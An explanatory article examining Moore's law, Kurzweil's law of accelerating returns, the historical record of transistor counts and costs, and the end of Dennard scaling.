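# Moore's law and other exponential trends as evidence of accelerating technology

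## What is the argument from exponential trends?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a pioneer of the integrated circuit. It is the most famous of many exponential trends, in which some measure of technology multiplies by a fixed factor at regular intervals. The amount of computation a dollar buys, the number of computers on the internet and the amount of DNA sequenced have all grown this way for long periods. Many forecasters take these trends as evidence that technological progress as a whole is speeding up, and that the coming decades will bring far more change than the last ones did.

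The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known case for that view, in books and essays since the late 1990s. He calls the underlying principle the law of accelerating returns and expects it to lead, around 2045, to "the Singularity", a period of change so rapid that people merge with their machines and human life changes irreversibly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, describes the law as a supposed proof that this outcome is inevitable.

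### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. At 7 per cent a year, 100 becomes 107, then 114.5, and after ten years about 197. Adding a flat 7 each year would give only 170. The time a growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time. At a constant growth rate g, this is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or a little over ten years at 7 per cent. The doubling time does not depend on the size of the quantity, so going from one to two takes as long as going from one million to two million.

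Forecasters usually draw these trends on a logarithmic chart, which gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 rises by the same height each time and makes a straight line. On an ordinary chart, the same growth looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a lake to illustrate how surprising this growth can be: when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of it, seven more doublings are enough to cover it all.

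The parable is sound, but Kurzweil also writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive, and he places the present close to it. An exponential curve has no such point. It only appears to bend, at a place that depends on the scale of the chart. On an ordinary chart of ten doublings, the bend appears around the eighth, and on a chart of twenty it appears around the eighteenth.

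In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks. If 100 grows by 10 per cent, then 20, then 40, it reaches 110, 132 and about 185, and the line on a logarithmic chart curves upward. Mathematicians call this a double exponential because the growth rate in this example also grows exponentially.

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The standard example is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls as the quantity approaches the limit. Suppose ten rabbits live on an island with space for 1,000, and would double in number every year if space were unlimited. Their yearly numbers would be roughly 10, 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724, 924, 994. Unlimited doubling would start 10, 20, 40, 80. Someone counting the rabbits for the first three years could hardly tell the two patterns apart, and could not work out from the counts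 how many rabbits the island can hold.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and the law as a property of every evolutionary process. His argument about technology has four steps.

1. Better tools speed up the making of tools. In a short statement of the law for the website Edge, Kurzweil gives the example of computers themselves: engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and now design them on workstations that work out many of the details. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, growth is exponential.
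2. Success attracts money. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it. The computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects; by 2005, Kurzweil notes, its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars and its research budgets had grown to match. In his mathematical model this second feedback makes the growth rate itself rise, which gives a double exponential.
3. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. A paradigm, in Kurzweil's usage, is one technical approach to a task, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. It brings exponential growth until engineers have exhausted its potential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, with features only a few atoms wide.
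4. A new paradigm takes over when the old one is exhausted. Kurzweil counts five in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. Joined end to end, the S-curves make one continuing exponential.

The last two steps answer the objection that exponential growth always runs out. Kurzweil himself cites rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of grass. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to a book on the future of technology, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until it has consumed its fuel or blown it apart. Kurzweil agrees that growth within any single paradigm runs out, but he and Bess disagree about whether new paradigms will keep replacing old ones. Kurzweil is confident they will because he thinks innovation draws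 on accumulated tools and human ingenuity, which don't run short as grass does. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but he doesn't expect growth to reach it this century.

Kurzweil states the fourth step more confidently than the historical evidence warrants. That evidence consists mainly of four transitions from one paradigm to the next, all in one field. The reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a new paradigm will arrive without a gap, or that it will improve as fast as the old one did.

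The smoothness of the trend lines also needs explaining, since nobody can predict which research projects will succeed. Kurzweil (2006), in a talk, compared technology to a gas, which obeys precise laws as a whole even though the path of each molecule is unpredictable. That comparison works best if there are many projects and they are largely independent. The 2001 essay includes a rival explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". If chip companies stay on the line because they all plan around it, its smoothness gives little reason to expect a smooth trend in a field without such a plan.

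### The trends Kurzweil cites

The 2001 essay and the 2005 book apply the law to a wide range of technologies. The book has about forty charts, some on subjects as far from chips as patents and education spending. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of Kurzweil's choice of subjects, "you name it, he'll plot it on a log scale". The argument relies mainly on seven trends.

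| Trend | Kurzweil's evidence | What he uses it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001 | Growth outlasts any one paradigm, and its rate rises |
| Memory | Charts of working memory and magnetic storage | Storage also improves through mechanical and magnetic advances, so the pattern does not depend on transistors alone |
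| Communications | Wireless capacity doubling every 10 to 11 months | Small S-curves follow one another, as the theory predicts |
| Internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) | From 20,000 to 80,000 in two years in the 1980s; from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later | Growth that looks sudden was predictable long before |
| DNA sequencing | A genome project that critics expected to take thousands of years finished within its planned fifteen | Biology can improve at the pace of computing |
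| Miniaturisation | Devices shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade | Mechanical technology follows the pattern too, and leads to machines on the scale of molecules |
| Brain scanning | Resolution and bandwidth doubling every year, as of 2005 | Researchers will be able to copy the brain's methods into software |

The genome project is Kurzweil's favourite example for explaining exponential thinking. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, researchers had collected 1 per cent of the genome halfway through the project, and seven more doublings would take that past 100 per cent. Another of the book's charts, *Growth in Genbank DNA Sequence Data, Base Pairs and Sequences*, uses data from GenBank, a public database of DNA. GenBank held 680,338 base pairs, the units of the DNA sequence, in 1982 and 28.5 billion in 2002, so it doubled about every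 16 months on average.

The forecast of human-level machines also relies on progress in brain scanning, because such machines need software as well as fast chips. Kurzweil (2020), in essays collected for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary, concedes that without knowledge of how the brain works, a powerful computer would be just "an extremely fast calculator". The argument assumes that better scans will provide that knowledge. The computing charts don't depend on this assumption, and a sharper picture of the brain does not by itself explain how it works.

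The seven trends also measure different things. Computation per dollar measures performance for a given cost. The number of internet hosts measures adoption, which slows when most potential users have joined. GenBank's size is a running total, so it would keep rising even if laboratories added less each year than the year before. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore reflect cheaper technology, more users or a larger budget, and some of these are more likely to last than others.

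In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a statement to a US House committee, Kurzweil generalized from such cases that technologies, above all information technologies, double every year in capability and price-performance (the performance that a fixed sum of money buys). A list of fast-improving technologies cannot establish a rule that broad. Establishing it would require a sample in which slow-improving technologies had the same chance of being included.

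### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his law of accelerating returns, his date of 2045 for the Singularity and his forecast that a machine will pass for human in written conversation by 2029. He now states the law more narrowly, as a claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He also relies more openly on a single chart, of computation per dollar from 1939 to 2023. When an interviewer for the radio programme Science Friday asked why he had been right about AI when others were not, Kurzweil pointed to the straight line on that chart.

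In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that the line for computing bent upward and that the doubling time had fallen to one year. In 2024 he described a roughly straight line and a doubling time of about sixteen months. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. Doubling every year would have made it about 262,000 times as much. The growth he reports is enormous, but it is ordinary exponential growth at a slower rate than the one he gave in 2001. It does not show the second feedback, in which success attracts money and raises the growth rate.

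### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first hundred years' worth would take only 25 calendar years. This claim is separate from the yearly doubling of computing power. It rests on charts of historical milestones and on how long inventions take to spread. By Kurzweil's count, the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, and the web took seven years.

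Suppose the rate of progress doubles every ten years, starting in 2000 at one year of progress per calendar year. After t years the rate is 2^(t/10), and the total progress after T years is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1). For a century, that gives 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. The first hundred years' worth takes about 30 calendar years.

Kurzweil's higher figures probably come from a cruder count that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. This gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for the century and 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 for two and a half decades. It also gives 10,220 years of progress after ninety calendar years, which fits the 10,000 in the summary of *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk he gave to the Long Now Foundation. The discrepancy matters little. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2000), Jim Fehlinger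 fitted a curve that comes close to 20,000 with a doubling time just under ten years. On that curve, more than half of the century's progress falls in its last decade.

One problem with the argument is that it is unclear what "years of progress" measure. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, extends the ten-year doubling backwards and finds that the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have matched all human progress from a million years BC to 1992. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he holds that the rate of acceleration has itself increased, so earlier doublings took longer. But his figures for recent history are almost as hard to accept. In the 2005 book he equates the achievements of the whole twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and expects another twenty years' worth by 2014. It is difficult to name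 a measure by which the years from 2000 to 2014 equalled the century that produced the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer.

Bess's objection to the claim fails because it assumes that each block of progress takes half as long as the one before. Kurzweil writes that one such block will take fourteen years and the next seven. Bess keeps halving the interval and concludes that within about 27 years, a century's worth of change would fit into eight hours. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the intervals shrink more slowly. The first four blocks take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes about eleven months.

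Fehlinger suggests that even if technology advances exponentially, a linear forecast may predict more accurately when a particular invention will appear, if people's expectations also grow exponentially. In a novel written in 1956, Robert Heinlein imagined household robots by about 1970. They had still not arrived by 2000, although on Kurzweil's curve the world had by then made more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate.

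### Three conclusions

Arguments from exponential charts often conflate three conclusions that need different evidence. The most modest conclusion is that one particular quantity has grown exponentially. Records can settle this if people agree on the measure. Kurzweil prefers calculations per second per dollar to a count of transistors because it also captures improvements in computer design, and the two measures can diverge.

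The record of past growth alone cannot establish that the growth will continue, as the example of the island rabbits shows. That prediction also needs support from either a mechanism, such as Kurzweil's four steps, or a history of successful forecasts from similar trends.

The boldest conclusion, that technology as a whole is accelerating, would not follow even if every chart in the 2005 book were accurate and every trend continued. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and whether it amounts to acceleration depends on how much benefit each doubling brings. If every doubling of computing speed brought the same benefit, exponential hardware improvement would yield only steady gains. Components that improve slowly also limit the gains from those that improve quickly. If a product costs 100, half for chips whose price halves every year and half for labour whose price stays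 the same, its cost falls to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, and never drops below 50.

A commentary in TCS Daily (2005) used the argument to project productivity growth. If innovation drives productivity and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, then productivity growth should double each decade too, from 3.5 per cent a year in the decade ending in 2005 to 7 per cent in the decade ending in 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade ending in 2025.

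## How well have transistor counts followed Moore's predictions?

Transistor counts are the best-documented trend cited as evidence that technology is accelerating, and Gordon Moore published forecasts that we can check against them. The comparison takes some care because Moore changed both the growth rate and the quantity it applied to, and other people attached his name to claims he never made.

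### The forecast of 1965

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) per chip would make each component cheapest. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond some point the cost of ruined chips outweighs the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest with 50 components on a chip. That number rose as manufacturers got better at avoiding defects.

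Moore estimated that this number had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year" and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 components by 1975. He didn't expect space to be a problem, because existing techniques could fit a quarter of a million components on a square inch of silicon.

The evidence for yearly doubling was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. The line starts from a single transistor in 1959, so sixteen yearly doublings give 65,536 by 1975. The cost estimates in the same article point to a lower figure. Moore expected the cheapest chips of 1970 to hold about 1,000 components, 20 times as many as in 1965. At that rate, they would have held only about 20,000 by 1975.

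### What chips held in 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, the chip company he had co-founded, reviewed the forecast at an engineering conference. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year. His example for 1975 was a new 16,384-bit memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a line.

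The memory chip Moore used as his data point for 1975 stored about 16,000 bits, a quarter of the 65,000 components he had predicted, although a bit can take more than one component to store. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the most thorough check of Moore's numbers, Ilkka Tuomi noted that Moore plotted this chip at about 32,000 components but used about 64,000 in his calculations. Intel also introduced a more conventional memory chip in 1975, with one transistor and one capacitor for each of its 16,384 bits, or about 33,000 components. Processors were far simpler, and Intel's 8080, the chip behind the first popular personal computers, had 4,500 transistors.

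If the 33,000-component chip is the right comparison, Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is an error of one year at yearly doubling. That is very accurate for a ten-year forecast based on five data points. Growth from 50 to 33,000 components in a decade is a doubling every 13 months.

Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available. One of these, a CCD memory chip, was not a typical product, since Intel stopped making it after a few months. Tuomi points out that a chip's date also depends on how it is chosen. Memory chips with 16,384 bits were available by 1976, but they could be dated to 1983 based on shipments, which presumably peak when production is cheapest. Using the later date would lengthen the doubling time since 1965 from 14 months to about 23.

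### From one year to two

Moore used the 1975 talk to explain where the growth had come from. He split a roughly 64,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors:

- Chips had become about 20 times larger in area.
- Finer lines, and narrower spaces between them, let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area.
- The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other.

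Moore had measured the first two factors and calculated the third, cleverness, by division. If the best chip of 1975 really had 33,000 components, cleverness contributed a factor of about 50. This doesn't affect his main point that cleverness would soon run out. The CCD already packed its components almost as tightly as possible, and he thought further cleverness could add a factor of four at most.

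Moore expected the other two factors to keep growing as before. Together they had multiplied the count by 640 in sixteen years, which is a doubling every 21 months. He rounded this to two years and expected growth to slow to that pace by the end of the decade.

Moore's new rate of doubling about every two years was roughly right, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected, so chips in the late 1970s held fewer components than he had forecast. CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted their data, and the last gains he expected from cleverer design never arrived.

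The meaning of the curve also changed. In a 1979 article that Tuomi discusses, Moore presented it as the limit of what was technically achievable. Most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 fell below it, some by a factor of a thousand. Moore explained that the industry had produced no chips close to the limit between 1965 and 1968 because engineers could not yet design useful products that complex. A curve drawn only through the most complex chips of their time is smoother than the history of the products people bought.

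### Where the 18 months came from

Many books, articles and official reports give the doubling time as 18 months. Tuomi quotes Moore's denial: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." The usual explanation is that the figure comes from the Intel executive David House, who reasoned that chips would gain speed as well as transistors, so their performance would double every 18 months even though the transistor count took two years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates this to around 1975.

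Tuomi rejects this explanation because clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, rose only about fourfold in the first decade of microprocessors. But a fourfold rise, or a doubling every 60 months, is enough. If transistor counts double every 24 months and performance is proportional to transistor count multiplied by clock speed, the doubling time T for performance satisfies 1/T = 1/24 + 1/60, which gives about 17 months. The proportionality is a crude assumption, but the result is close to 18 months. The 18-month figure probably began as a claim about performance, and later writers applied it to transistors.

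Doubling every 18 months instead of every two years makes a very large difference over long periods. From 1971 to 2025, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 134 million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by 69 billion. A count that started at 2,300 transistors would reach 309 billion at the slower rate and 158 trillion at the faster one. No processor in 2025 had close to 158 trillion transistors.

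### Testing the two-year rule

Intel's *Press Kit* attaches a condition to the two-year rule: the doubling should come "with minimal rise in cost". The usual starting point for a test is the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors. The rule then implies

N(t) = 2,300 × 2^((t − 1971)/2),

or about 218 billion transistors in 2024 and 309 billion in 2025.

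The B200, an AI processor that the American company Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, within 5 per cent of the number the rule predicts after 53 years. Its 2025 successor, Blackwell Ultra, also has 208 billion, a third fewer than the rule predicts for that year. New designs arrive in steps, so a chip can look on schedule one year and late the next without any change in the underlying trend.

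A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a chip. Each of these Nvidia processors consists of two dies, separate pieces of silicon that share a package and work as a single processor. By contrast, the company Cerebras makes its 2024 WSE-3 processor from almost an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many dies.

| What to count | Figure in 2025 | Compared with the 309 billion implied by the rule | Average doubling time since the 4004 |
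|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary die (half of Blackwell Ultra) | 104 billion | About a third | 2.1 years |
| A package of two dies (Blackwell Ultra) | 208 billion | About two-thirds | 2.0 years |
| A whole wafer (Cerebras WSE-3) | 4 trillion | 13 times as many | 1.8 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre (Blackwell Ultra die) | About 130 million | Not comparable | 2.8 years |

The total count has grown faster than density because dies have also become larger. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres and a Blackwell die measures roughly 800. Of the 25 doublings between them, about six came from the larger area and 19 from tighter packing. Chip makers can hardly increase the area further, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon cannot expose a field larger than about 860 square millimetres, so Nvidia joins two dies. The Cerebras processor's huge count comes entirely from its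 area, since its transistors are less densely packed than Nvidia's.

The prediction also depends on the starting chip. If the two-year rule starts from a memory chip with 16,384 transistors in 1975, it predicts 550 billion in 2025, almost twice as many as when it starts from the 4004.

Density has not grown steadily either. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, David Burg and Jesse Ausubel (2021) found that the density of Intel's chips rose in waves between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold increase every nine or ten years is a doubling about every 2.9 years, close to the figure in the table. These waves are S-curves like those in Kurzweil's theory, but they are much shorter and all fall within what he counts as a single paradigm, integrated circuits.

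Record-breaking processors are also weak evidence about ordinary ones. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026) averaged the transistor counts of CPUs, or general-purpose processors, for each year from 1975 to 2025. He used the geometric mean so that a few giant chips would not dominate, and compared the results with a line that doubles every two years. The averages fall below the line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His chart leaves out graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI chips and many of the largest recent chips. An average can also fall behind because manufacturers sell more small, cheap processors, even if the best ones keep pace.

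The chart's data come from a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Koomey (2026) reports in *MIT processor database just released* that MIT opened the database to the public on 17 November 2026 and that it covers both CPUs and GPUs, so other researchers can now repeat the comparison for each type.

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis on the statistics website The Stochastic Parrot, used Wikipedia's list of microprocessors and found that transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years on average from 1970 to 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later chips are scattered much more widely around the trend, probably because "microprocessor" now covers such different products. With that much scatter, the analysis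 could easily miss a real slowdown.

The two-year doubling rule has described transistor counts in the largest processors well for half a century, although recent processors have kept pace only by combining multiple dies in one package. The rule fits ordinary CPUs less well, and it has never described transistor density well.

### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the word "exponential"

In 2002, Tuomi argued that Moore's law "never was valid", because even the transistor counts of Intel's own processors had not grown at a steady rate. They doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families of the 1990s.

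Transistor counts then jumped as Intel put more of a computer's fast memory on the same die as the processor instead of on separate chips. In 1998 the company released a version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, another that had 19 million because of the added memory. Much of the catching up in the late 1990s therefore came from moving memory onto the processor die.

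Tuomi's figures rise from 2,250 transistors in 1971, for the Intel 4004 (Intel's website gave a slightly lower count), to 42 million in 2000. Over the whole period, the count doubled every 24.5 months on average, almost exactly as Moore had forecast in 1975.

Kurzweil rejected Tuomi's conclusion in a reply published in 2003. They disagreed partly because they used the word "exponential" differently. For Tuomi, an exponential process has a fixed growth rate and depends only on its current state, like money in a fixed-interest account. Kurzweil used the word for growth that keeps multiplying over long periods, even if the rate varies. He cannot have meant a fixed rate, since by his own figures the doubling time for computation per dollar had fallen from three years to one.

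By the strict definition, Tuomi was right about Intel's processors. But their transistor counts still rose nearly 19,000-fold in 29 years. This is the kind of growth Kurzweil had in mind, and its irregularities do not make it less dramatic.

But the irregularities matter a great deal to forecasters. Transistor counts grow 44-fold in a decade if they double every 22 months, and less than fivefold if they double every 54 months. A forecaster using the two-year rule would have expected a 32-fold increase over ten years and could have been badly wrong in either direction.

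Tuomi and Kurzweil also disagreed about the future, and later events supported Kurzweil. Tuomi thought the industry had been lucky that a new market (first calculators, then personal computers, then the web) had appeared each time chip makers produced more than their customers needed. He wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and expected Moore's law to become an increasingly misleading guide now that computing was a significant part of the economy.

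Doubling every two years remained a good rule for the largest processors. Starting from 42 million transistors in 2000, it gives 172 billion in 2024, and the B200 has 208 billion. Demand for AI had created yet another market for chips. The comparison favors the rule because it moves from a desktop processor on one die to a far more expensive AI processor on two. Even so, a forecaster who had taken Tuomi's advice and expected a sharp slowdown would have done worse.

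### The cost of a transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost, and he expected the cost per component to fall by 90 per cent between 1965 and 1970. Intel's definition of Moore's law still includes a condition about cost. A package with two dies uses twice as much silicon as a package with one, so it can meet the predicted transistor count without making transistors any cheaper.

The decline in the cost of transistors has slowed. In slides for a talk, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) listed this among the changes facing processor designers. He noted that transistors now cost money even when a chip doesn't use them. Earlier, when transistors became much cheaper with every generation, designers could afford to add them for small gains in performance.

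In *AI Chips*, a 2020 Georgetown University report, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimated that customers paid about $9,300 for a finished wafer from the manufacturing generation known as 7 nanometres and about $17,000 for one from the next generation, 5 nanometres. That is a 1.8-fold increase, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, advertised the same increase in the density of logic circuits. On these figures, a transistor cost about the same in both generations. The price of a new process usually falls as it matures, so the comparison may understate the eventual drop in cost per transistor. Even so, the result is far from Moore's 1965 expectation that the cost of each component would fall as chips held more of them.

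Transistor cost matters for the argument from exponential trends because economic benefits depend largely on it. If a chip with twice as many transistors costs twice as much, a customer can do no more with a fixed budget than before, unless the new transistors are also faster or use less energy.

### Did the industry make the law come true?

Throughout the chip industry's history, companies have had strong reasons to keep improving at a regular pace. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild and later his co-founder at Intel, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected costs to fall quickly. Tuomi writes that this became standard practice in the industry. A company that sets prices this way loses money if progress stalls, so it has to invest in making the expected progress happen.

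From the late 1970s, competition in memory chips pushed manufacturers to a common pace. The main product was DRAM, the working memory of a computer. Different manufacturers' DRAM chips were nearly interchangeable, and the cost of making them fell steeply as production increased. The first company to sell a new generation could therefore cut its prices before its rivals had started selling theirs.

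From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, DRAM density doubled about every 26 months. Companies could fall behind by attempting too much at once as well as by moving too slowly. For the 64-kilobit generation, around 1980, most American companies tried to get ahead by using techniques intended for the following generation, which delayed them. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead, and had also benefited from a joint research programme in which the Japanese government covered 40 per cent of the cost. They reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals, and by 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

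This kind of rivalry would have kept companies on pace even if none of their managers had heard of Moore's law. The law became a self-fulfilling prophecy in a stricter sense when the industry began writing it into shared plans. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals, design software and testing equipment, and a supplier that is ready two years early earns nothing in the meantime. Industry groups therefore published roadmaps that set out what manufacturers would need and when. If every supplier prepares for the next generation to arrive in a particular year, it is much more likely to arrive then.

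Tuomi disputes that Moore's law drove the industry, since he thinks the industry never followed it. He found that the 2001 international roadmap defined the law as a doubling every 18 months but used a doubling time of three years in its near-term forecasts for microprocessors. This is evidence against the idea that companies followed a single doubling time, but they may still have coordinated around the dates in the current roadmap and used "Moore's law" as a name for the general expectation of progress.

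Coordination explains why progress was steady better than it explains why progress was fast. Transistor counts grew fastest between 1959 and 1975, before the law had a name and before anyone planned around it. A roadmap also cannot make a difficult technical problem easy, and the industry has kept to its schedule only by doing more and more research.

The latest plan from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chip makers, runs to a "0.3-nanometre" generation in 2038 (Anton Shilov, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, 2026). Generation names like this one stopped matching the size of any part of a transistor long ago. From the 0.7-nanometre generation, imec expects manufacturers to be able to stack the two types of transistor in a logic circuit instead of placing them side by side. Further gains in density will depend increasingly on shrinking whole cells,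 the small groups of transistors that perform basic logical operations.

This partly fits Kurzweil's expectation that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat ones, but the change is coming later than he expected and is more gradual than a switch from one paradigm to another. The roadmap is also a plan by people with an interest in its success, so it is weaker evidence about 2038 than a record of similar plans succeeding would be.

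Chips improved steadily partly because the industry had an agreed measure of progress, nearly interchangeable products, customers who bought each new generation and suppliers who worked to the same timetable. Few other fields have all these conditions. A trend in a field without them may still be exponential over several decades, but forecasters should allow for larger changes in its doubling time than Tuomi found at Intel.

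## What happened to speed, energy use and memory prices as transistors shrank?

Until the early 2000s, new generations of chips had more transistors, ran faster and used less energy for each calculation, and memory became cheaper. These trends moved together for so long that it hardly mattered which one a forecaster charted. After that, the largest processors kept gaining transistors at about the old rate, but their clock speeds almost stopped rising, their energy efficiency improved more slowly, and memory and disk prices no longer moved in step with the other trends.

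### Dennard scaling

The link between smaller and faster transistors is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. His manager, Critchlow, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that in 1970 their group needed memory transistors a fifth of the usual size. They decided to scale down a design they already understood instead of starting from scratch.

These transistors are switches. A voltage on the gate, an electrode on top of a thin layer of insulation, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same number, k, and adjust the chemistry of the silicon to match.

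1. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. Electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter distance.
2. The current, I, falls by a factor of k. So does the capacitance, C, which is the charge a circuit has to store for each volt.
3. Switching time is proportional to V × C / I, where V is the voltage. All three are k times smaller, so the switch is k times faster.
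4. Power is V × I, so each transistor uses k² times less.
5. Each transistor also takes up k² times less area. A chip of the same size can hold k² times as many, and its total power does not change.

In Critchlow's example, k = 5, so a chip holds 25 times as many circuits, runs five times as fast and gets no hotter. The group built transistors at both sizes, and the measurements closely matched the theory. In commercial chips, k was typically about 1.4 per generation, which meant twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast and using about 2.8 times less energy per switch.

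The industry did not follow this recipe consistently. From the early 1970s until the late 1980s, chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. Smaller transistors at a constant voltage run hotter, and by the early 1980s heat was becoming a serious problem. Chip makers solved it by switching from circuits that drew power all the time to CMOS circuits, which drew almost none except when their output changed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the switch cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30. Voltages started to fall only afterwards, to 3.3 volts, then 2.5, then 1.8. Leading processors therefore followed Dennard's full recipe, with size and voltage falling together, for little more than a decade.

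### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to pass. This leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold by 100 millivolts. Leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies it by 100,000.

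By the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power. Engineers could not hold the threshold voltage steady and keep lowering the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two, so both voltages nearly stopped falling.

Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold voltage does not scale with the rest of the device, and that making it scale would require lowering the temperature by the same factor. Refrigeration does reduce leakage, but in most computers it costs more than it saves.

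The table shows what one generation of shrinking brings, for k = 1.4, with and without a fall in voltage.

| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 times less | 1.4 times less |
| Power per unit of area at the old clock speed | 30 per cent less | 40 per cent more |
| Power per unit of area at 1.4 times the old clock speed | Unchanged | Doubled |

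The switch to CMOS in the 1980s fits Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms well, but no similar replacement for CMOS was ready in the 2000s. The National Research Council noted that many of the devices then under development also worked by controlling the flow of electrons over an energy barrier, so they would face power limits of their own.

### Why clock speeds levelled off

Falling voltage had helped keep clock speeds rising, but designers had also divided the work of a processor into smaller steps, so that less had to be done in each tick of the clock. A tick lasted 60 to 90 switching delays of a standard circuit in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003 and 2004. This made clocks about four times faster, on top of the gain from faster transistors. Designers could not repeat it, because even shorter steps added heat and complexity without much extra performance. Like the "cleverness"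 in Moore's account of early chips, it contributed only temporarily to a trend that looked permanent.

Leaving aside the benefit of smaller transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its 1989 i486 but used 23 times as much power, so each instruction took almost four times as much energy. By the early 2000s, processors were approaching 130 watts, the limit for air cooling according to the National Research Council.

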